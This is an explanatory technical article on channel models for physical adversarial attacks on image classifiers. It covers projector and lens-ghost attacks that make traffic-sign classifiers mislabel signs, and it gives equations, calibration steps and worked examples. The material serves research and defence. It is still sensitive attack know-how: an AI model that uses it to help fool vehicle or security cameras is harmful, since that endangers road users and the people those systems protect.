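# Channel models in physical adversarial attacks on vision systems: predicting the pixels a classifier receives

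## From a digital pattern to the pixels a classifier receives

A physical adversarial attack makes a vision system mislabel what its camera records by changing something in the world, for example by projecting an image onto a road sign or sticking a printed patch to it. The attacker normally computes the pattern as an array of pixel values. A projector or printer turns these values into light or ink, light travels through the air to a surface or a lens, and the camera converts the light it receives back into pixel values. Each step alters the pattern, so the vision system receives different values from the ones the attacker computed. A channel model is a function that predicts the received values from the original ones. The word "channel" comes from communications engineering, where it means whatever lies between transmitter and receiver. Researchers use channel models to compute patterns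 that still work after these alterations, and to estimate how vulnerable a system is without photographing every case.

The target is usually an image classifier, a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as types of traffic sign. The class with the highest score becomes the label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to change the label. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also requires the altered input to stay similar to the original by some measure of distance. Physical attacks often relax that condition. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020), a study of attacks that project patterns into a camera's lens, does not require the change to be small, on the grounds that people seldom look at the images inside an automated system.

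A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a class the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. If f_i(y) is the score of class i for an image y, the targeted condition is argmax_i f_i(y) = t, where t is the chosen class, and the untargeted condition is argmax_i f_i(y) ≠ t_true, where t_true is the correct class. In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling (2020) extend both conditions from image files to projected light. Targeted attacks need a much more detailed pattern. Man and colleagues tested a 1,000-class classifier on images they predicted rather than photographed, and reached nearly 100% targeted success with patterns of 15 by 15 coloured blocks or finer, while 3 by 3 blocks were enough for untargeted success.

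Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and can perhaps only submit inputs and read the outputs. A physical attack can be white-box for the classifier and black-box for the camera. The stronger attacker in *GhostImage* knows the classifier's architecture and parameters, and can therefore calculate how each input pixel affects each score, but doesn't have the lens design, the camera's processing software or the images the camera takes. This attacker instead shows known patterns to another camera of the same type, records the resulting pixel values, and fits a function that predicts the pixel values from the pattern.

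### From photographed printouts to a channel model

Early research on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could give the classifier a file directly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs and passed them to Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time.

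The outcome depended heavily on how they had made the pattern. With a one-step method that changed pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 255, the classifier labelled 36.3% of the files and 36.4% of the photographs correctly, so on this measure printing and photographing did not weaken the attack. With an iterative method that pushed each image towards its least likely class, accuracy was 1.0% on the files and 60.0% on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods make subtle joint adjustments to many pixels, which printing and photographing destroy. Each setting used only 102 images, but the difference between 1.0% and 60.0% is unlikely to be due to chance.

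They did not model the printer or the camera. They treated everything between the file and the photograph as one "photo transformation" and left explicit modelling to later work, expecting it to raise success rates. For projected light, Man and colleagues presented *GhostImage* at a security symposium in October 2020, with a "trained end-to-end channel model" that runs from the colour value sent to the projector to the colour value in the camera's final image. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) described their own method, for light reflected off objects, as the first in the literature to model the instrument and the environment explicitly, although *GhostImage* had appeared earlier.

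### The channel and its stages

Let p be the digital pattern, the pixel values that go to the projector, printer or display. Let x be the clean scene, the pixels the camera would record without the attack pattern, and let y be the perceived pixels, the values in the camera's final image, which the classifier takes as input. At any one pixel each of these is three numbers, for red, green and blue. A digital attack assumes

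y = x + p.

A physical attack obeys

y = T(p, x),

where T is the channel, which also depends on the conditions of the scene, such as distance and background light. Man and colleagues treat the plain sum as what an ideal channel would deliver, and use "channel effects" for whatever makes the perceived pixels differ from the intended ones. Readers who go on to the original papers will meet other letters for the same quantities.

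| Quantity | Symbol | Man and colleagues | Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Huang and Ling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital pattern | p | δ (one pixel), Δ (whole pattern) | f | x |
| Clean scene | x | x | g₀ | I with subscript x₀ |
| Perceived pixels | y | y | g | I with subscript x |
| Channel | T | g, h_f and h_o combined | T | π |

The letter x needs care because Huang and Ling use it for the projector's input. The clean image g₀ of Gnanasambandam and colleagues differs slightly from an image taken with the projector off, because they first light the object with a uniform grey and measure changes from that baseline.

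A digital pattern is first either printed in ink or projected as light. A projector's light output is not proportional to the pixel value, so doubling the value does not double the light. The light spreads as it travels, so a camera facing the projector from twice the distance gets about a quarter as much. The light either enters the lens directly or first reflects off an object, whose surface absorbs some colours more than others. The camera's sensor then converts the light into electrical readings, with some noise. Finally, the image signal processor, which can be hardware or software, turns these raw readings into a colour image, typically adjusting the colours and compressing the result.

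Automatic exposure does not fit neatly into this order. The camera measures the brightness of its image and adjusts the exposure time or aperture to suit, so extra light in one part of the frame darkens the rest.

How p and x combine depends on the route. When a projector illuminates an object, as in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, where a real stop sign came out labelled as a speed limit, the surface filters the pattern, and identical patterns on a white wall and on a red shirt give different pixels. *GhostImage* uses light that enters the lens and bounces between its elements, forming a faint secondary image, a ghost, on top of the picture of the object. That light never touches the object, so the object's colour does not filter it. A printed pattern emits nothing. It covers the surface and reflects whatever light the room supplies, and for a pattern of this kind the digital assumption is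 pasting rather than addition: y equals p inside the patch and x outside it. (A display also covers what is behind it, but supplies its own light.)

### What the channel does to one pixel

For example, a pattern p = (60, 0, 0) is meant to redden a grey pixel x = (100, 100, 100), on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their digital sum is (160, 100, 100). If the camera's red channel picks up only half of the added red and its green channel picks up a tenth, the pixel becomes (130, 106, 100). If automatic exposure then darkens the whole image by a fifth, the camera records about (104, 85, 80). Red ends up about 20 above the other two values instead of the intended 60. This shift in colour and brightness is systematic, meaning that it is the same every time under the same conditions, so an attacker with a good model can compensate by sending a stronger or differently coloured pattern.

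Such shifts probably matter more when they weaken the pattern relative to the scene. Kurakin and colleagues changed the brightness and contrast of adversarial images in software, which undid fewer than 5% of those made with the one-step method and the basic iterative method, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. These changes acted on the scene and the pattern together, so they roughly preserved the ratio between them. A projector channel can weaken the pattern without dimming the scene, which likely explains why Gnanasambandam and colleagues report that a projected pattern without compensation leaves the object correctly classified.

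Pixel values vary between repeated captures of the same pattern. Man and colleagues found that pixel values inside a ghost follow Gaussian distributions, so T adds random variation as well as fixed shifts. Suppose the red value of 104 is an average with a standard deviation of 6, and the label changes only when red reaches 103. Then about 43 captures in 100 fall short, even though the average is above the threshold. Correcting the average colour does not remove this variation, but the attacker can move the average further past the threshold, or optimise the pattern over many randomly sampled conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation.

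A channel that loses resolution averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose the pattern should add 40 to the red of one pixel and nothing to the three others in its 2 by 2 block, but the channel cannot carry detail finer than the block. All four pixels then receive the average, 10. The total added is still 40, but the contrast that the classifier was supposed to respond to is gone. In *GhostImage*, the highest pattern resolution that fitted inside a ghost fell from 32 by 32 projector pixels at one metre to 2 by 2 at five metres. Noise also damages fine patterns. In software tests by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the adversarial examples made by iterative methods, far more than changes in brightness and contrast did.

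A projected pattern cannot produce every colour. To turn the grey pixel into (40, 100, 100) by addition, p would need a red value of −60, and a projector cannot emit negative light. The projector's maximum output is also a limit. A deep red surface with x = (180, 20, 20) reflects so little blue that the strongest blue the projector can emit might raise the last value only to 35. A pixel's achievable set contains all the perceived colours that permitted patterns can produce there. According to Gnanasambandam and colleagues, the size of this set determines which objects an attack can affect. They found a bright red shirt and a shiny apple hard to attack, and they attribute this to the optics rather than the algorithm. Their uniform grey illumination enlarges the set somewhat, because the projector can dim below the grey as well as brighten above it.

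Huang and Ling make the same point against the shortcut of computing an ordinary digital attack on a photograph of the scene and then inverting the projector to find the matching pattern. The digital attack may require changes inside a shadow that the projector's light cannot reach, or brightness beyond the projector's range, and even a perfect inverse cannot produce these. Compensating for a systematic shift is limited in the same way, since every increase in p uses up part of the range.

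### Digital, emulated and physical success

A success rate is the share of attempts in which the label meets the attacker's condition, and its meaning depends on where y came from. The digital success rate uses images made by adding the pattern to an image file or pasting it in. The emulated success rate uses images that a channel model predicts, and the physical success rate uses images that a camera captured. Man and colleagues report the last two separately, as "emulation results" and "experimental results".

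The digital-to-physical gap is the attack's digital success rate minus its physical success rate, which is the drop caused by the whole channel. The digital rate minus the emulated rate is the part of the drop that the channel model predicts. The emulated rate minus the physical rate is the part it misses, and a negative value means that the model overestimated the drop. For example, if the digital, emulated and physical rates are 95%, 60% and 50%, the gap is 45 points, of which the model predicts 35 and misses 10.

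The subtraction only makes sense for one fixed set of patterns. A pattern optimised through a channel model may do badly when pasted into a file, because its colours compensate for distortions absent from the file. The digital rate minus the emulated rate can then be negative. The optimisation can also exploit the model's errors, which would push the emulated rate above the physical one.

The gap between digital and captured results also depends on what the digital images already include. In the simpler *GhostImage* attack, which projects a shrunken picture of the desired sign, Man and colleagues first reduced the digital pictures to the resolution each distance allows. The digital success rate for creating a sign where none exists therefore falls from 98% at one metre to 14% at five, and the gap excludes that loss of resolution. Headline figures may also come from emulation. Apart from a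 small trial with a security camera, the paper's results on two further image datasets come only from predicted images, which the paper justifies by the earlier agreement between emulation and experiment.

Success rates for untargeted physical attacks need a control, because photographing an image can cause mistakes without any attack. In the one-step test of Kurakin and colleagues, the classifier mislabelled about a fifth of the photographs of clean images. They also defined the destruction rate. Among images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, it is the fraction labelled correctly again after a transformation such as photography. For the one-step method, the destruction rate was 12.5%, yet the classifier was equally accurate on the altered files and their photographs, because other images were newly mislabelled in the photographs and offset those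 that were corrected.

Agreement between emulated and physical success rates can hide the same kind of offsetting. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed seven real scenes in three dimensions, rendered printed patches inside them and compared the results with matching photographs. The renderings agreed with the photographs on the overall success rate to 99.30%. Flat pasting, which only rotates, scales or warps the patch in the image, reached 93.54%, but in close views from a steep angle it could predict high success where the real patch almost never worked.

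## Projector response, surface colour and background light

For a projector that lights an object, Gnanasambandam and colleagues, who call their method OPAD, predict each perceived pixel y from the digital pattern p with one equation:

y = V M(p) + b.

M is the projector response, a curve for each colour channel that converts a digital value into emitted light. V is the 3 by 3 colour mixing matrix, which gives how much of the emitted red, green and blue light reaches each camera channel. b holds the three values the camera records from daylight or lamps alone. M is the same at every projector pixel, but V and b change with the surface. For example, the white letters on a stop sign have a different V from the red paint around them. Six photographs of known patterns are enough to fit M, V and b for a scene.

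### Where the equation comes from

The equation is older than projector attacks on classifiers. Researchers at Columbia University developed it so that a projector could show images on a brick wall or a painted door without the bricks or paint showing through. Nayar, Peri and colleagues, in *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections*, derived each entry of V from the physics of light:

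V_ij = ∫ w_j(λ) s(λ) q_i(λ) dλ.

At each wavelength λ, w_j is the light in the projector's colour channel j, s is the fraction that the surface reflects towards the camera, and q_i is the sensitivity of the camera's channel i. The integral sums their product over all wavelengths. An off-diagonal entry, such as projector red into camera green, is positive whenever the two channels overlap in wavelength and the surface reflects light there. Nayar and colleagues found a large overlap between the projector's red and the camera's green on every square of a strongly coloured test screen.

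Their equation has no separate term for room light. Grossberg, Peri and colleagues (2004), in *Making One Object Look Like Another*, accounted for environmental lighting and applied the method to three-dimensional objects. Gnanasambandam and colleagues credit this work for the projector model in OPAD and add the classifier. Compensation searches for the projector input that produces a given appearance, whereas OPAD also searches for an appearance that the classifier will assign the chosen label.

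Some attacks use a simpler correction. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, projected known colours onto a white background and fitted a single colour transformation. This corrects for the projector and camera, but not for variation in colour across the target.

Compensation of this kind can be very accurate on a flat screen in a laboratory. Nayar and colleagues projected plain grey images onto a screen with dark grey squares. Compensation kept the root-mean-square error below 3 grey levels out of 255, whereas the error without it exceeded 60 in some cases. They used the grey-only version of the method, which needs one response curve per pixel and no colour matrix, so the result is little evidence of how well compensation works on strongly coloured surfaces.

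OPAD's equation also has no term for the projector's blur, the camera's tone curve, or the clipping of values above the camera's maximum. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026), which studies projector attacks that work from several camera positions, classes the equation as an "explicit radiometric model". Its own attack uses a longer chain that includes these three effects and the angle between the surface and the camera. In OPAD, V can account for that angle as long as nothing moves. Gnanasambandam and colleagues handle blur outside the equation by giving all the pixels in a block, often 8 by 8, the same update.

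The camera's tone curve makes the same added light change pixel values more in dark areas than in bright ones. Suppose the camera raises each light level, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. Adding 0.10 then increases the pixel value by 0.17 at a point with light level 0.05, but by only 0.06 at a point with light level 0.50. Nayar and colleagues correct for this by measuring the camera's response beforehand and undoing it before they fit V. OPAD's equation is an approximation for the finished pixels of an ordinary camera, and is probably most accurate for small changes around the calibration conditions.

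### One pixel of a red surface

This invented example applies the equation to a red surface. All values run from 0 to 1, where 1 corresponds to 255 in an image file. The projector response is M(p) = p^2.2 in each channel. The rows of V are (0.60, 0.05, 0) for the camera's red channel, (0.04, 0.10, 0.02) for green and (0.01, 0.03, 0.08) for blue, and the background is b = (0.15, 0.05, 0.05). Because the surface is red, the camera's red channel receives 60% of the projector's red light, but its green channel receives only 10% of the green light and its blue channel only 8% of the blue light.

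A mid-grey input has the value 0.5 in all three channels. Since 0.5^2.2 is about 0.22, the projector emits 22% of its maximum light rather than half. The perceived red is 0.15 + (0.60 + 0.05) × 0.22, or about 0.29, and the same calculation gives 0.08 for green and for blue.

| Projector input p | Emitted light M(p) | Perceived pixel y |
|---|---|---|
| Off (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0.05, 0.05) |
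| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | (0.29, 0.08, 0.08) |
| Full green (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.20, 0.15, 0.08) |
| Full white (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.80, 0.21, 0.17) |

Even full green light leaves the pixel more red than green, because the background adds 0.15 to the camera's red channel, which also picks up some of the projector's green light.

Suppose the attacker starts from mid-grey and wants perceived green to rise by 0.05 while red and blue stay the same. Adding 0.05 to the green input raises the emitted green light from 0.22 to 0.27, but the camera's green channel picks up only a tenth of that increase, so perceived green rises by 0.005. To get the full 0.05, the attacker has to invert the equation, solving first for the emitted light, V⁻¹(y − b), and then for the digital value, which gives about p = (0.45, 0.89, 0.14). Green is close to its maximum, and red and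 blue are lower than before to offset the green light that reaches the camera's red and blue channels. Almost no blue light is left to remove, so perceived green can hardly rise any further while perceived red and blue stay the same.

If the attacker can also vary red and blue, full white light gives the highest possible green value, 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.21. The projector therefore cannot produce a pattern that needs a green value of 0.28 at this pixel, however well the attacker has measured the channel.

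### The achievable set

The permitted inputs for one pixel form a cube, since red, green and blue can each take any value from 0 to 1. M stretches some parts of the cube and squeezes others, but it acts on each colour separately, so the result is still a rectangular box. V then shears the box so that its edges point along the columns of V, which here are (0.60, 0.04, 0.01) for the projector's red light, (0.05, 0.10, 0.03) for green and (0, 0.02, 0.08) for blue. Adding b moves the darkest corner to (0.15, 0.05, 0.05). The resulting slanted box is the achievable set.

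M moves colours within the box but does not change its shape, so an attacker with an inaccurate M will miss the intended colour. V and b largely determine which colours are available.

Because of the slant, the three channels cannot take their values independently. In the example, a green value of 0.20 is below the limit of 0.21, but it is possible only if red is at least 0.65, because some of that green comes from the projector's red light. Red is the largest of the three values everywhere in this set. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a study of patterns projected onto stop signs, describes the same restriction for a real sign. It calls the achievable set "projectable colors" and reports that most projections on a stop sign look reddish, whereas a printed sticker can be black or white.

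The volume of the set measures how much freedom the attacker has at a pixel. Because M runs from 0 to 1 in the example, the volume is |det V|, or about 0.0043, so the pixel can take about 0.4% of the colours that an image file can hold. If the surface were white, the diagonal entries for green and blue would also be 0.60, and the volume would be about 0.21, or 50 times as large.

In practice the set is smaller, because Gnanasambandam and colleagues use only the middle of the projector's range. At high inputs, a small change in the digital value causes a large change in light, which makes the forward prediction unstable, and at low inputs the inverse calculation is unstable. In the red example, going from 0.9 to 1.0 adds nine times as much light as going from 0.1 to 0.2. Restricting the inputs to between 0.2 and 0.8 would cut the volume of the set to about a fifth and lower the green limit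 from 0.21 to 0.15. The projector that Man and colleagues used saturated at the top of its range instead, so higher inputs added little light.

OPAD begins by projecting uniform grey light, which moves the starting point away from the darkest corner of the set of reachable colours. This adds no colours to the set, because the final pixel depends only on the total input to the projector.

For a whole image, the achievable set contains every combination of the colours available at the individual pixels. An attack is possible if some image in this set lies beyond the classifier's decision boundary. OPAD also limits how far the captured image may differ from the clean one. Gnanasambandam and colleagues analyse this for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Without the limit on visible change, the best attack on such a classifier turns each projector channel fully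 on or fully off at each pixel, depending on whether that light raises or lowers the target score.

Suppose the score is green minus red and the label changes when the score exceeds zero. The red pixel scores −0.21 under mid-grey light. The best input has no red and maximum green and blue, which raises the score to −0.03. About two thirds of the improvement comes from removing red light that the projector had supplied. The score is still negative, so with these optics no pattern can change the label from this pixel alone.

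### Coloured, overexposed and glossy surfaces

A strongly coloured surface reflects very little light in part of the spectrum, which makes some entries of V small and flattens the achievable set. In the extreme case V is singular, so the set collapses into a plane or a line and some colour changes are impossible at any brightness. Nayar and colleagues at Columbia ran into this limit before anyone used the model for attacks. When they tried to make a strongly coloured screen look uniformly grey, they came close at most brightness levels, but at level 200 out of 255 the projector lacked the power to compensate for some of the colours.

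"Saturated" can describe a pure, intense colour or a pixel that has reached the camera's maximum value. In the second case, the attacker has little room to change the pixel, even if the surface reflects plenty of light. If background light alone brings the red value to 0.95, a projector can raise it by only 0.05 and cannot lower it. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacking a bright red shirt to its high red pixel values. If red stays at its maximum in all the calibration images, the fitted red row of V will be close to zero, so the model would also predict little or no change in red.

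Gloss affects the direction of the reflected light. A matte surface scatters light widely, so a camera in almost any position receives some of it. A shiny apple reflects part of the light like a mirror, which can overexpose one spot and leave the camera with less of the projector's light elsewhere. According to Gnanasambandam and colleagues, the matrix V is nearly singular for reflective objects, while fabrics and rough surfaces are easier to attack.

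Lovisotto and colleagues, on the other hand, found traffic signs easier to attack than other objects because their material is highly reflective. The two findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much projector light reaches the camera rather than how shiny the surface looks. Road signs typically have a coating that returns light towards its source, so that drivers can see them by their own headlights, while an apple has no such coating.

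### The test on four objects

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested OPAD on a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy bear. They made 16 targeted attacks on each object, one for every combination of four target classes, two image classifiers and two ways of limiting the change to the image. Of the 64 attacks, 31 (48%) succeeded.

| Object | Poncho | Wool | Buckler | Whiskey jug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
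| Cardigan | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 16/16 |
| Basketball | 2/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 8/16 |
| Mug | 0/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/16 |
| Teddy bear | 0/4 | 3/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 3/16 |

The object mattered much more than the classifier. Attacks produced the target label in 17 of 32 attempts on VGG-16 and 14 of 32 on ResNet-50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between objects, with 16 successes out of 16 for one and 3 out of 16 for another, is far too large to be due to chance. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute it to the optics, saying that the teddy bear and the mug have small achievable sets.

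The classes also seem to have affected the success rates. Three of the mug's four successes had a whiskey jug as the target, and all three of the teddy bear's had wool. These targets most resemble the objects, so the decision boundary was probably closer and a smaller change was enough. In a separate test, changing a book's label to "comic book" took a weaker pattern than changing it to "pretzel", which fits this explanation. The teddy bear's result is also hard to explain optically, because it had the lowest success rate even though teddy bears are normally made of fabric, which is supposed to be easy to attack. Measuring the volume of the achievable set for each object and reporting it next to the success rate would make the comparison more convincing.

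The 64 attacks also give a less precise estimate than their number suggests, because each of the four objects contributed 16 similar attacks on the same surface. If the attacks were independent, 31 successes out of 64 would be compatible with an underlying rate between about 37% and 60%, so the actual uncertainty is wider than that. The 48% average also depends on which objects were chosen, and it might have been close to 100% if the other three had been cardigans too. The test shows that success can vary greatly between objects under the same method, but four objects are too few to identify which surface property is responsible.

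### Distance and ambient light

Lumens measure the total light a projector emits, and lux measures the light falling on each square metre of a surface. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of a 2,000-lumen projector, which provides about 2,000 lux when its light covers one square metre. Ordinary office lighting provides about 500 lux, and a sunny day about 18,000. At twice the distance with the same lens, the projector would provide only 500 lux, about the same as office lighting.

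In OPAD's equation, weaker projector light shrinks V and stronger ambient light increases b. A projector that delivers 2,000 lux can make a white surface in an office up to five times as bright as the lamps alone do. On a sunny day it can add only about 11% to the surface's brightness. If the camera sets its exposure so that the surface at its brightest in each setting is just below overexposure, each colour channel can vary between 0.2 and 1 in the office, but only between 0.9 and 1 in the sun. Ignoring colour mixing, the achievable set contains about half of all colours in the office and a thousandth in the sun.

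Lovisotto and colleagues measured the effect on a real stop sign, varying the ambient light from 120 to 600 lux. Their projector provided about 800 lux of white light at the sign. They counted the video frames in which each of two traffic-sign classifiers did not recognise the sign.

| Ambient light | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| 180 lux | 90.53% | 99.95% |
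| 300 lux | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 lux | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 lux | 12.79% | 69.05% |

These are untargeted attacks, so the percentages are not comparable with OPAD's, and Lisa-CNN occasionally missed the sign even without an attack. Success still clearly fell as the light increased, most likely because the achievable set shrank. Lovisotto and colleagues fitted a new colour model (a small neural network instead of M, V and b) and computed a new pattern at every light level. The model's prediction error fell from 0.020 to 0.011 as the light increased, although this may be partly because strong ambient light leaves less colour variation to predict. The loss that remained after optimisation, which measures how far the predicted images were from fooling the classifier, rose from about 0.01 to 9.12 for Gtsrb-CNN. The attack's weakness in bright light could therefore be predicted from the calculation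 before anyone filmed the sign.

The ratio of projector light to ambient light is not enough to predict the success rate, which also depends on the classifier. At 600 lux, the projector still supplied more than half of the light on the sign when it showed white. Under these conditions, Lisa-CNN missed the sign in about two thirds of the frames, while Gtsrb-CNN missed it in about one in eight.

### Lighting and colour as a defence

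Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest that defenders can use the same geometry by arranging the environment so that important features of an object are close to saturation, which leaves a projector little room to change them. Defenders could do this with lighting or the object's colour. The researchers also suggest constantly illuminating the object with known patterns. They leave testing these ideas to future research, though their own attack on a stop sign failed at the camera's highest sensitivity setting, where many pixels were saturated.

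Overexposure also removes detail that the classifier needs to recognise the object normally. A camera with automatic exposure would darken the image if someone added strong lamps, moving the features away from saturation again. The lamps would still help because they reduce the projector's share of the total light, and the results of Lovisotto and colleagues at 600 lux suggest that even moderate lighting can make a large difference for some classifiers. Colour alone looks less promising as a defence against untargeted attacks. Most of a stop sign is already a strong red, yet in dim light both classifiers failed to recognise it in nearly every frame.

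## Lens ghosts and automatic exposure

A strongly coloured surface limits a projector that lights the object, but it gives no protection when the light goes straight into the camera. *GhostImage* models this second case. Its channel includes reflections inside the lens and the camera's automatic exposure instead of a term for the object's surface. These determine where the pattern appears in the image, how much detail it carries and how bright it is next to the object.

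### Why a ghost appears away from its light source

A ghost comes from light that reflects twice between the glass surfaces of a lens before it reaches the sensor. It takes the shape of the aperture, so a six-sided aperture produces a hexagon. Light can take many such reflection paths, so one bright lamp often produces several ghosts.

Man and colleagues use ghosts because a projector's direct image appears wherever the projector stands, so it could overlap a road sign only if the projector stood in front of the sign and hid it. They prove that adding a lens between the object and the camera does not solve this problem. A ghost solves it because it appears in a different part of the picture from the projector.

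Light that forms a ghost by reflecting twice inside the lens crosses some of the glass more than once, so the lens bends it by a different total amount than the light that forms the direct image. For light arriving close to the lens's axis, the distances of the direct image and the ghost from the centre of the picture are both proportional to the tangent of the angle of arrival, with different factors. The angle cancels in their ratio, which should therefore stay the same wherever the source is.

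Man and colleagues found this ratio by experiment. They moved a flashlight around in front of a camera and recorded the pixel positions of the flashlight and its largest ghost. If A is the position of the source, O the optical centre of the image and G the position of the ghost, then the distance from A to O divided by the distance from O to G was always the same number k, and

G = O − (A − O)/k.

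In their set-up, k was about 0.4, so the ghost appeared on the opposite side of the centre from the flashlight and 2.5 times as far from the centre. For example, with the centre at (640, 480), a source at (600, 500) produces a ghost at (740, 430).

Each ghost has its own k. Man and colleagues allow k to be negative, which puts the ghost on the same side of the centre as the source. If k is greater than 1, the source is further from the centre than its ghost, so it can be outside the picture while the ghost is inside. A defender who searches the image for a suspicious bright lamp may then find nothing.

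*The Heat is On*, by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, gives the same rule for thermal cameras, which some vehicles use to detect pedestrians at night. In its formula k is 1, so the ghost of a hot object appears at the mirror-image position through the optical centre. The paper also says that ghosts keep the shape of the source in thermal cameras but not in ordinary colour cameras. *GhostImage* gives a counterexample in which a standard object detector recognised a stop sign projected into a ghost. The disagreement probably comes from the kind of light. An ordinary lamp is nearly a single point of one colour, so its ghost shows little more than the outline of the aperture. A projector sends different colours to different parts of the lens, and these differences appear in the ghost.

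### How much detail fits inside a ghost

A projected picture gets larger with distance, while the part of it that ends up in the ghost stays the same size, because the lens determines that size. The number of projector pixels inside the ghost is therefore

n = N F / S,

where N is the projector's total number of pixels, S is the area that the picture covers at the camera, and F is the small part of that area whose light forms the ghost. Doubling the distance makes S four times as large and leaves a quarter of the pixels. The number of pixels along each side of the ghost halves.

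The constants in the paper allow a check. The projector has 1,024 by 768 pixels and a throw ratio (distance divided by picture width) of 20. At one metre, the picture is 5 cm wide and 3.75 cm high, with about 42,000 projector pixels per square centimetre. F is 0.0156 cm², the area of a square with sides of about 1.2 mm, so the ghost contains about 650 projector pixels, or roughly 26 by 26.

| Distance | Pixels a side, from the constants | Pixels a side, starting from 32 | Pixels a side in the experiments |
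|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 m | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 m | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 m | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 m | 5 | 6 | 2 |

In the last column, only the step from one metre to two follows from the rule, although Man and colleagues state that all the grids do. After that, they halve the grid with every additional metre, whereas the rule halves it only when the distance doubles. At five metres, the rule would leave about 41 projector pixels in the ghost, but the experiments used 4.

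The paper gives no reason for this. Rounding down to the nearest power of two would give 8 pixels a side at three metres, which Man and colleagues used, but also 8 at four metres and 4 at five, which they did not. Blur could have made finer grids useless at long range, and they mention that captured ghosts look blurred, but not as a reason for choosing coarser grids. They may have picked a convenient sequence. The starting value is doubtful too. According to the paper, a throw ratio of 7.2 gives a 9 by 9 grid at one metre, which agrees with the 26 in the table, not the 32. For 32 by 32, F would have to be about 0.024 cm².

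The discrepancy affects how to interpret the results at longer distances. A 2 by 2 pattern has 12 adjustable colour values, and a 6 by 6 pattern has 108. If the rule is correct, the experiments at four and five metres understate what the attack can do, because the patterns were coarser than they had to be. If blur limits the ghost to 2 by 2, the rule overestimates the detail that survives. Captures of finer patterns at these distances would show which is true.

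The number of projector pixels also varies greatly between cameras. At one metre, a second camera with a smaller aperture and a simpler lens allowed only 16 by 16, and a home security camera allowed 3 by 3. By the rule, the security camera's area F is about a hundredth of the first camera's.

### The brightness of the ghost and the object

The brightness model begins with the projector's output. Man and colleagues placed a light meter directly in front of the camera, one metre from the projector, and varied the pixel value and the power of the lamp. They fitted the readings with an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, and added a factor for distance:

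I = (c/d²) × I_max / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 8.9 |p| + 6.7 L − 7.8.

I is the illuminance, in lux, that the projector produces at the camera, and d is the distance in metres. |p| is the largest of the pattern's three colour values and L is the lamp power, both on a scale from 0 to 1. I_max is the projector's maximum illuminance at one metre, and c is a fitted constant.

At half lamp power, a pixel value of 0.5 gives 50% of the maximum, 0.75 gives 90% and 1 gives 99%, so the top quarter of the range adds very little light. The curve is less convincing for dark inputs, because at full lamp power it gives a quarter of the maximum for a black picture, although a projector normally emits almost nothing for black. The published constants also conflict. With c = 0.25 and I_max = 1,200 lux, the projector could never exceed 300 lux at one metre, but the same list gives its illuminance there as 400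 lux. The numbers agree if c = 1.

Illuminance falls as 1/d², so a projector that supplies 400 lux at one metre supplies 100 at two metres and 16 at five. The number of projector pixels in the ghost falls at the same rate, so the pattern gets coarser as it gets dimmer.

Next comes automatic exposure. Man and colleagues attached a sheet of white paper to a blackboard, beside the ghost but not under it. As they turned up the projector, the paper became darker in the image. They describe this with the dimming ratio

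g = E/(I + E),

where E is the ambient illuminance, the light that is present without the projector. A camera that tries to keep the overall brightness of its image constant would behave in this way. When the light rises from E to E + I, it has to reduce the exposure by the factor E/(E + I).

The ghost gets brighter in proportion to I, but the camera also dims it by g. Its brightness in the image is therefore g r I, where r is a constant that Man and colleagues fit from measurements of the ghost on the blackboard. Putting the parts together gives

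y = g (r I H p/|p| + x).

Here y is the perceived pixel and x is the object's pixel without the projector. Dividing p by |p| keeps the pattern's colour but removes its brightness, which is already included in I. H is a 3 by 3 colour matrix that Man and colleagues fit by least squares from captures of random colours.

The rows of their H are (0.5, 0, 0.1) for red, (0, 0.5, 0) for green and (0, 0, 0.8) for blue, so a white pattern comes out slightly blue, at (0.6, 0.5, 0.8). Unlike the matrix V in OPAD, H is the same for every object in front of the camera, so a ghost can add blue light to a red stop sign as easily as to a white wall.

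### The ceiling on ghost brightness

Substituting the formula for g into the ghost's brightness gives

g r I = r E × I/(I + E).

The fraction I/(I + E) approaches 1 as the projector gets stronger, so the ghost's brightness approaches r E but never exceeds it. Beyond a certain point, additional projector light mostly makes the camera reduce its exposure further. Since I/(I + E) equals 1 − g, the whole model can also take the form

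y = g x + (1 − g) r E H p/|p|.

In this form, y blends the object at its normal brightness with the pattern at its maximum brightness. When the projector is off, g is 1 and only the object appears. As I increases, the object fades and the pattern becomes more visible.

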